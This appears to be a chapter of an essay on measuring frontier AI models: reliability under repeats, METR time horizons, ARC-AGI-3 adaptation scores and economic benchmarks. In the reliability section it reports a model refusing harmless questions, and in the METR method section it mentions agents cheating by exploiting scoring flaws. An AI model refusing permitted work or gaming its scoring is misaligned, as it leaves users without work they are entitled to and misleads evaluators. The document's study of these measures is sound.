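For newer models, the best evidence comes from questions that most people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions. In one question, the model sees a picture and has to count the coffee mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names, word order or the layout of a picture but require the same reasoning.

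Each model answered every question six times, without tools. The Google team used these answers to estimate the chance that a model would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each, 16 correct answers in all. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. On the stricter measure they averaged 86%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure, partly because it sometimes refused to answer harmless questions.

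The drop from about 97% to 86% is smaller than it would be if errors were random. At 97% accuracy, 16 independent answers would all be right only about 60% of the time, so the leading models' errors must be concentrated on particular questions. This is true of almost all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors. It had a 97.9% chance of answering a question correctly at least once in four tries and a 97.5% chance of answering correctly all four times, which makes it very close to the steady agent. Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is much more erratic, with chances of 83.6% and 52.6%.

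Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, because the top models solved essentially every family at least once. But a family counts as solved if a model answers any one of its four questions correctly once in 16 tries. On individual questions, GPT-6.2 Astra's few remaining errors seem to reflect a lack of ability. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions a model missed all six times, and half came from variation between runs.

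The remedies differ too. About 73% of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon used more computation for reasoning, its strict score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. More reasoning can catch calculation errors, but it apparently does little to correct a misread picture.

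Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong, so the exam concentrates on known weak spots and the 86% does not measure how often a model succeeds in everyday use. The exam also doesn't show that people are more reliable than the models. People working alone with pen and paper answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, below the leading models' single-try scores, and nobody tested them on repeats or variants.

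### Is reliability just accuracy in harder conditions?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that accuracy guarantees consistency only when it is perfect, and current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. Their argument answers a possible objection that all these measures are just measures of accuracy. On that view, getting a question right 16 times is a harder task than getting it right once, and a rephrased instruction is another test item. An agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent, so developers would only need to keep raising accuracy.

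The data support the sceptic more than that reply suggests. In the Princeton results, overall reliability and accuracy have a correlation of about 0.92 across the 15 agents, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Much of this comes from the Brier score, whose correlation with accuracy is about 0.93. That link is partly built in, because an agent that always claims to be certain has a Brier score equal to its accuracy. In Humanity's First Exam, the 18 models rank in almost the same order by the strict measure as by a single try, with only two pairs of neighbours changing places. Someone who only wants to know which model is better could therefore use plain accuracy and do nearly as well.

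But accuracy is much less informative about how an agent fails. Its correlation with outcome consistency is only about 0.43. Two of the Princeton agents had nearly the same accuracy, 50.3% and 52.8%, yet the first scored 0.55 for outcome consistency and 0.99 for robustness, while the second scored 0.73 and 0.85. Neither their accuracy nor their overall reliability scores, 0.80 and 0.73, would show a company choosing between them that the first is more robust and the second more consistent.

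Reliability scores can also mislead on their own. In the GAIA table of Princeton's *Benchmark*, an agent with 25.7% accuracy has a reliability of 0.82. GPT-5.5 has a lower reliability, 0.79, but got 62.8% of the tasks right, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. The weaker agent scored well on consistency largely because it kept failing the same tasks. Consistent failure is rarely a reason to choose an agent, so reliability should be reported with accuracy.

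The accuracy at which these differences stop mattering depends on the job. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can tolerate an assistant that is wrong one time in ten. In *New Paper*, their commentary on the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the threshold at 99.9% to 99.999% for agents that act alone where mistakes are costly. They think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, so they don't expect the trend to continue in a straight line, which would make agents perfectly reliable in about three years.

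## Measuring autonomy

People use "autonomy" to mean three things: how long a task a system can finish, how much help it needs in practice, and how much freedom its users allow it. A coding agent might finish a two-day job in a test, need correcting every hour in a real office, and have no permission to change the company's live website. Researchers measure task length far more carefully than the other two, so most claims about autonomy are based on it.

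### How to calculate a time horizon

An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task, which reduces the effect of one slow person. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took when checking the task.

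The AI agent then attempts each task six times without human help, within limits on time and computation. A program usually scores the result. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the chance of success from the logarithm of human time. The logarithm makes going from one hour to two count the same as going from eight to sixteen. The curve can take this form:

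p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ˢ)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, H is the 50% time horizon, and s sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, that probability is one half.

Suppose an agent attempts five tasks at each of five lengths. With six attempts per task, that makes 30 attempts at each length.

| Human time | Successes in 30 attempts | Success rate | Odds of success |
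|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 24 | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 2 hours | 20 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 15 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 8 hours | 10 | 33% | 1 to 2 |
| 16 hours | 6 | 20% | 1 to 4 |

The odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, so the curve fits perfectly with s = 1 and H = 4 hours. The 50% horizon is four hours and the 80% horizon is one hour. The curve fits real results only approximately.

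The gap between the two horizons is usually wider than this. In February 2026, METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes, about a fourteenth as long. These figures imply that s was about 0.53, so each doubling of task length cut the odds of success by only about 31%. Compared with a steeper curve with the same 50% horizon, a curve this flat predicts more success on tasks longer than that horizon and less on shorter ones. If it kept the same shape, the 99% horizon would be about nine seconds.

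The nine-second figure is at best a rough estimate. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at a similar pace, since the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. But an agent can have a 50% horizon of more than a working day and still fail at jobs that take a person an hour.

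A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so they may finish a two-hour task in much less than two hours. A developer also can't get a 1,000-hour horizon by having a model solve 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems, because METR counts only work that people couldn't easily split into independent pieces. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each fix reveals another fault.

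METR found that GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From one hour to 27

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best horizon was about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates that they now double about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year compared with roughly threefold on the older trend. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on newer and harder tasks with checkable answers.

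If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, around September 2027. The older trend pointed to 2030 (METR, 2026). Short-term forecasts have been difficult even for people close to the data. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. By March, she thought this was much too low because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The latest figure, 27 hours, is close to her January forecast, but it comes from a different set of tasks.

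The title of the November report continues "and are getting harder to measure". One reason for the difficulty is a shortage of long tasks. In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only five of those 31. Also, when an agent succeeds at nearly every task, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval for that length ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its predecessor's estimate was about five hours, so the data could barely rule out that the new model was no better. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours on this suite were unreliable.

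Longer tasks help, but timing people on them takes a lot of labor. Timing three people on each of 30 tasks that take 27 hours would require 2,430 hours, or about 300 working days, even if everyone succeeded. Failed or abandoned attempts would add hours without producing a usable completion time.

Comparing models with the people METR hires is also becoming less useful. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimization tasks. Beyond that point, the comparison can't show how much better the next model is.

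METR therefore added tasks that need judgment and can't be scored automatically. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Models are also improving at hard-to-score work, but scoring it takes experts' time, and experts can disagree about what is useful. These tasks matter a great deal for forecasts of AI that does its own research, because choosing what to study is part of research.

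### How far to trust the number

The most common objection is that METR mostly tests software work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the tasks as unrealistic and notes that people often share the chart to suggest that AI will soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR agrees that the chart can't support that conclusion. In follow-up work, it found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model with a 27-hour horizon in software could have a horizon of minutes in some other job.

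Even within software, the mix of tasks can affect the result. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the early suite had six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, most from cybersecurity contests. A developer could have raised its model's horizon by training it on such contests. The larger suite makes this harder, and METR keeps some tasks private, but the suite still has few tasks of the longest durations.

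Clean grading is a more serious problem, in my reading of METR's evidence, than the choice of field.

METR chose self-contained tasks with clear instructions to make the test fair to both people and AI, but most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR's original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and its follow-up found that they scored substantially lower when people judged their work as a whole. Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work are consistent with these findings. Hong graded the results by hand, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against the employee standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index.

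For very long projects, even the meaning of a horizon becomes unclear. METR asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job independently. METR can't answer this from its data because none of its tasks involve repeated exchanges with a person.

The human completion times are another weak point. METR's contractors are new to each project, so METR thinks its estimates are probably longer than an experienced insider would need. Leaving out failed attempts biases the estimates toward being too short, because it excludes the people who struggled most. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or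 lower horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would put a 12-hour horizon anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

The doubling time is much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, correcting the times would halve every horizon but leave the growth rate the same. The growth rate would change only if the proportional error varied with task length. That could happen if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check without more data. A steady doubling time also doesn't mean that each doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI.

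Statistical choices matter more as fewer tasks remain that are hard enough for the models. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following noise too closely. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier models. Such an uneven error can distort a trend, although horizons that double every 3.6 months would make up a 20% reduction in about five weeks.

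### How much help agents need at work

The best evidence of how often people step in during ordinary work comes from AI companies' records of their own staff, because a test without human help can't measure this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimated the share of research tasks that coding agents finished without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

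The type of task mattered as much as its length. Agents succeeded unaided at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers used up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents, a cost that a time horizon doesn't include.

A 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from such data that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it badly overstate what AI can do. At 80% success, Naam compares a projected horizon of 26.7 hours with company figures of about 12 minutes at OpenAI (133 times shorter) and nine minutes at Google (177 times shorter).

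The huge ratios come partly from Naam's projection, which extended METR's results using Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR's own figure of 27 hours is for 50% success. If the horizon for 80% success is again about a fourteenth of that, it is roughly two hours, or about ten times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

A tenfold gap is still large, but some of it may come from how each organisation defines task length. METR's times are for newcomers. If OpenAI based its times on its own researchers, a job it counted as two hours might take one of METR's contractors a day. Some research tasks may also have no solution, so even a person would fail. Naam's data come from only two companies, because Anthropic has not published comparable figures. The comparison is good evidence that METR's horizon is not the length of job an employee can delegate without supervision. It is weaker evidence about how quickly the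 underlying ability is growing. In OpenAI's own data, the unaided success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

By October 2026, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Google's safety report on the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google also found no significant acceleration of its AI research and development as a whole.

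The 88% is a share of changes, so it doesn't mean that people did 88% of the work. A one-sentence correction and a day of rewriting could each count once. But a person had to be available for nearly nine changes in ten. A company in that position can produce more code with the same engineers, but it still needs them.

### How much freedom users allow

The amount of help a system gets also depends on the rules it works under. If a company requires an engineer to approve every plan, a person will steer every code change, however capable the model is. A figure such as Google's 88% can therefore reflect company policy as well as the limits of the AI.

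Morris and colleagues' six-step scale describes how much an AI is permitted to do on its own, from a person doing everything to an AI acting alone. An agent in METR's tests is at the top step because it works without human guidance, but the same agent may be several steps lower at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it wants that system to work under human supervision too, which would keep it below the top step.

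Users can also give an agent too much autonomy, for example by leaving it running overnight with full access to their files even if it can't be trusted with an hour's work. A useful record of permitted autonomy would list the actions that need approval, how long the agent may work between checks, what it can access and who can stop it. These details depend on the deployment, so two companies using the same model could correctly report different levels.

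## Measuring adaptation to new tasks

A model that finishes a 27-hour programming job may have been trained on thousands of similar jobs, so its time horizon is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar task. The best-known test of adaptation counts how many moves a system needs to work out a game it has never seen.

### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

The computer scientist François Chollet explained the reasoning behind that test in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He distinguished skill, which is how well a system does a task, from *skill-acquisition efficiency*, which is how much skill it gains at new tasks for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. For example, if two chess players are equally strong but one has played 500 games and the other 50,000, the first learned far more efficiently, and you couldn't tell this from a match between them.

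Training data can raise a model's skill at a task without making it more efficient at learning new ones. A developer who wants a high score on one kind of puzzle can have a model create and solve more puzzles of that kind, check the solutions automatically and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few test puzzles are really new to the model. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states that this probably happened, by accident or on purpose, with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, Chollet's test of coloured grids. Those puzzles store each colour as a number. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, although its instructions didn't mention ARC-AGI or which number stood for which colour. Its training data evidently included ARC material, though not necessarily the private test puzzles.

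### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, released the third version in March 2026. It consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by acting. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

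The games' designers left out letters, numbers, familiar objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". Players need only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the expectation that objects persist and collide. Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set of 55 and keeps the remaining 55 for its annual competition.

To get a human baseline, ARC Prize paid nearly 500 members of the public to play at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, once each. For every level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it by number of actions and takes the median. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* then gives this rule for each level an AI completes:

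level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Here h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the AI took. Reasoning and tool use don't count as actions. An unfinished level scores zero. The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, and it can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The total is the plain average of the game scores.

Suppose an AI finishes four levels of a five-level game.

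| Level | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 1.15 (capped) | 2.30 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 15, so the game score is 6.61 / 15, or 44%. Counting only completed levels would give 80%. Blind trial and error greatly lowers the score under this rule, but the total doesn't always show how a system fails. An AI that finishes every level with twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%, and so does one that matches the baseline in a quarter of the games and completes no levels in the rest.

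ARC Prize often says that people can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. This is a much weaker claim than that a typical person can finish them all. In the data accompanying ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people completed the public games in 145 of 342 attempts (42%), and only two of 14 players finished the game labelled bp35.

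ARC Prize also changed the scoring three weeks after launch. It originally used the second-best player on each level as the baseline, but on at least one level an unlucky early choice could make that baseline unreachable. It also capped level scores at 1, so a player who beat the baseline on every level but one still couldn't get full marks. On 14 April, it switched to the median player and raised the cap to 1.15, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). Together, the changes added only about half a percentage point to scores, so they don't explain the gains that followed.

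### Astra's two scores

The best models scored below 1% in March. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the semi-private games, using two different harnesses. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry from move to move. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer built. For Astra, these features preserve its private reasoning between moves and summarise the conversation when it gets too long.

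ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each setting for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. Astra did better with the adapter at the lowest reasoning setting than without it at the highest. At maximum effort, the run with the adapter also cost a third less, probably because the model didn't have to work out the same things again.

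OpenAI had already found the same effect in an earlier model. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the official July harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and short notes about them, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Bigio and Sanders estimate that the average human tester scored 48% on those games. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that a standard setup without any one company's settings keeps comparisons between models fair.

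Both sides have a point, because they want to know different things. The standard harness is better for comparing models, since each gets the same help. The adapter is closer to what customers use, and arguably closer to the human test, since the players could remember their earlier moves. ARC Prize has accepted part of this argument. At launch, it said that official scores would not use a harness, arguing that a future AGI shouldn't need outside help designed for the task. It now publishes results for both harnesses and labels them separately.

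What a harness adds still matters. Astra's adapter gives the model back its own thoughts and contains nothing about the games. Other harnesses contain strategies that people worked out, so some of the credit for adapting belongs to those people. A team at Duke University built one while looking at three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tested it on the others. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues told models to write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened and use it to plan. That raised Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 to about 99%, although only on public games and with a second attempt at those that went badly.

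Astra came up with a similar method without prompting. In its notes it invented a compact shorthand for objects, rules and planned moves, which worked as a small model of each game. Human designers had recently supplied this kind of method from outside, so the new model's unprompted use of it is better evidence of adaptation than the score alone.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web did too, and later corrected this in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The fair comparison uses the standard harness for both models, where the score rose eightfold in about two months, from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%.

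### Fewer moves than people

In the adapter run at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI even after AI could finish the games.

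This result measures efficiency only by the number of actions, so an AI can think for as long as it likes between moves without lowering its score. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra therefore needed less experience of each game than people did but much more money. The number of actions may matter more for learning in a place where mistakes are expensive, such as a chemical plant, while the price of running the AI may matter more for routine office work.

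Newer models have improved on Astra in the standard harness. The table combines the launch results, the results in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the December scores from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). All the results are from 2026.

| Model | Reported | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
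| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

With adapters, the benchmark is saturated. The standard harness still separates the models, and there Claude Fable 5.2 leads.

### Why a perfect score does not prove AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It said at launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system had this ability, and repeated this after Astra's results. The benchmark's games are small, their rules never vary at random, and each has a fixed goal. Much of what people learn, such as how to manage a team, has none of these features.

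The foundation designs its tests to find tasks that are still easy for people and hard for AI. Because passing such a test shows only that one particular gap has closed, the foundation can consistently treat low scores as evidence against AGI without treating high scores as proof of it. But this reasoning requires low scores to reflect the model's own limits. In April, ARC Prize called its human data "the receipt" for its claim that AGI did not yet exist. Three months later, OpenAI showed that Sol's poor result came partly from a harness that discarded the model's reasoning, so the low scores of that period were weaker evidence than they seemed.

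High scores can mislead too, because a developer could train a model on thousands of invented games in the same style. ARC Prize tries to prevent this by giving the private games different mechanics from the public ones. A specialised system built for a contest on these games can still do well without being able to learn much else. Tufa Labs, one of the winners of ARC Prize's December competition, scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 with a system that runs offline, Faisal reports, up from the 12.58% with which it won a preview contest in August 2025.

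ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with a new idea, not just discovering existing rules.

### Learning that lasts

ARC-AGI-3 measures adaptation within one session. A player has to remember the rules of level 2 at level 5, but can forget everything when the game ends. The human players had only one attempt at each game, so the benchmark has no data on what people or models retain after a game ends.

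Lasting learning would mean that experience in one session improves a system's performance in a later one, without anyone supplying records of the first. Success at ARC-AGI-3 is weak evidence of this. What Astra learns about a game is stored in the notes and reasoning that the harness carries forward, and its score falls when the harness carries forward less. The model itself doesn't change, and this same limitation explains GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories.

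Saved files could provide a partial substitute. Astra, running in a harness called PRO-LONG that let it run code, wrote programs for a maze game, including one that found routes and another that predicted the guards' patrols. A later session could reuse them if someone kept them. But a saved program helps only if the system finds it, recognises that it applies and notices when the rules have changed. A person who has played many such games also gets better at approaching new ones, and that skill is harder to store in a file.

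Tests of lasting learning are much less developed than tests of learning within a session, as the survey of launch benchmarks in *Cognitive Dark Matter* suggested. So a high adaptation score in late 2026 nearly always means adaptation within a session.

ARC Prize's games could be the basis of a better test. For each game, its researchers estimate the fewest actions someone who already knows the rules would need, and compare this with the best first attempts by people. The difference is roughly the number of actions used for exploring. After a system has played a game, testers could give it a week of other work and then have it play new levels of the same game. If it had kept what it learned, it would skip most of the exploring that a fresh copy of the same model would need. Returning human players would provide the baseline. Testers would also need to check the system's older skills, because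 training a neural network on new material can damage them.

### Are the games too peculiar?

Some critics doubt that puzzles like these measure anything general. "There's nothing about ARC that's general. It's so specific and weird," the computer scientist Ben Recht told Science News in 2025, referring to the first version. That version also had a limited number of possible grids, so a system with enough computing power could generate many answers and pick the best fit. When OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on it, *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked whether the result was evidence of intelligence or a sign that the test measured it poorly.

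The third version largely prevents success by brute force. Its designers required that random play win a level at most once in 10,000 tries, and every wasted action lowers the score. They also rejected games that were too alike, judging this by whether one short program could solve both.

They say the games are deliberately strange. If the games resembled real work, a model could draw on what it had read about that work, and the test would measure existing skill instead of the ability to learn. Everyone starts a strange game as a beginner. This is a good reason to use unfamiliar tasks, but it doesn't show that a system that learns strange games quickly will also learn a new job quickly. One studio designed all the games, and they share a format. An older proposal by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, which the AGI Society lists among its tests of general intelligence, would instead have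 a computer generate a wide range of interactive environments. That would reduce the influence of one team's taste, but we would still need evidence that the results carry over to real jobs.

ARC Prize's own evidence for such a link is historical. OpenAI's reasoning models were the first to do well on the original ARC-AGI, in late 2024, and similar models went on to transform programming. This one success is encouraging, but scores on many other benchmarks were also rising at the time.

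Astra's results are less encouraging. The Next Web reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on its Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, the same score as the model it replaced. Either the index hardly measures adaptation, or learning ARC Prize's games is a narrower ability than the games' designers hoped.

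## Measuring economic impact

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately unlike real work, so even a perfect score doesn't show whether a system is worth paying for. To find out, researchers ask professionals whether an AI's work is good enough to accept, ask businesses whether they use AI, and check whether the economy produces more as a result. Success on one of these measures doesn't guarantee success on the next. In late 2026 the best models do many office tasks at least as well as experienced professionals, but only a quarter of US businesses use AI, and any gain in productivity is small and open to dispute.

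### Comparing an AI's work with an expert's

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) is OpenAI's test of whether an AI can match an experienced professional at office work. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, it chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those where at least 60% of the tasks are digital. The resulting 44 occupations, from lawyers to audio technicians, together earn $3 trillion a year.

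Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished product. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a spreadsheet with a quote for a prospective client. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

For 220 of the tasks, a second expert in the same occupation compared the professional's work with the AI's, without being told which was which. A single comparison took more than an hour. The score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score in the original results, 47.6%, in autumn 2025. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

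If two equally good professionals competed and tied in 14% of comparisons, each would win 43%, for a score of 57% counting wins and ties. The target for human-level work is therefore 57%, rather than 100%. Claude Opus 4.1 was a little below that level, and GPT-5.5 is well above it.

The grading has weaknesses. Experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, although averaging over several graders reduces this problem. They could also sometimes guess which product came from an AI, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. OpenAI, which runs the test, also sells one of the leading models.

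The larger limitation is that each request in GDPval contains all the context the AI needs, and the AI answers once, without asking questions or getting feedback. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or conversations with other people. When they gave a model less context, its results got worse. GDPval's requests already specify what the client wants, and working that out can be most of a job.

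Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, found that about 5% of the public tasks are set at a date that has since passed, another problem that grows with time. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

### Why there is no newer GDPval percentage

OpenAI has since stopped featuring the original GDPval score. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gave ratings from GDPval-AA, a version run by Artificial Analysis. The results tables for GPT-6 Astra list other tests of professional work but not GDPval.

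GDPval-AA compares models only with each other, so it doesn't show how often a model would beat a human professional. It uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866, against a reference model fixed at 1600. On the usual Elo scale, that 266-point gap means Claude's work would beat the reference model's about 82% of the time.

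Even on two tests of office work, scores can move in opposite directions. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA, which means Sol's work would win about 56% of head-to-head comparisons. On AA-Briefcase, a test of multi-week projects with thousands of source files, Astra scored about 90 points higher than Sol. Astra took 24 turns per GDPval-AA task, compared with Sol's 45, so it may have stopped too early on the shorter jobs.

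### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 freelance projects that clients had already paid for, including product animations, floor plans, music arrangements and web applications. The AI receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished project. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would consider the result at least as good as the freelancer's. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*.

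The projects in the *Remote Labor Index* total more than 6,000 hours of work, worth over $140,000, according to Epoch AI. A few very large projects account for much of this. Projects average 29 hours, but the medians are about 11.5 hours and $200, according to Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety.

When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% (six of 240 projects). The latest results are in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, where Claude Fable 5 leads with 15.8% (38 projects). Its score was 16.1% when the newsletter Import AI (2026) covered the update in July. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Nobody appears to have published results for the stronger models released since.

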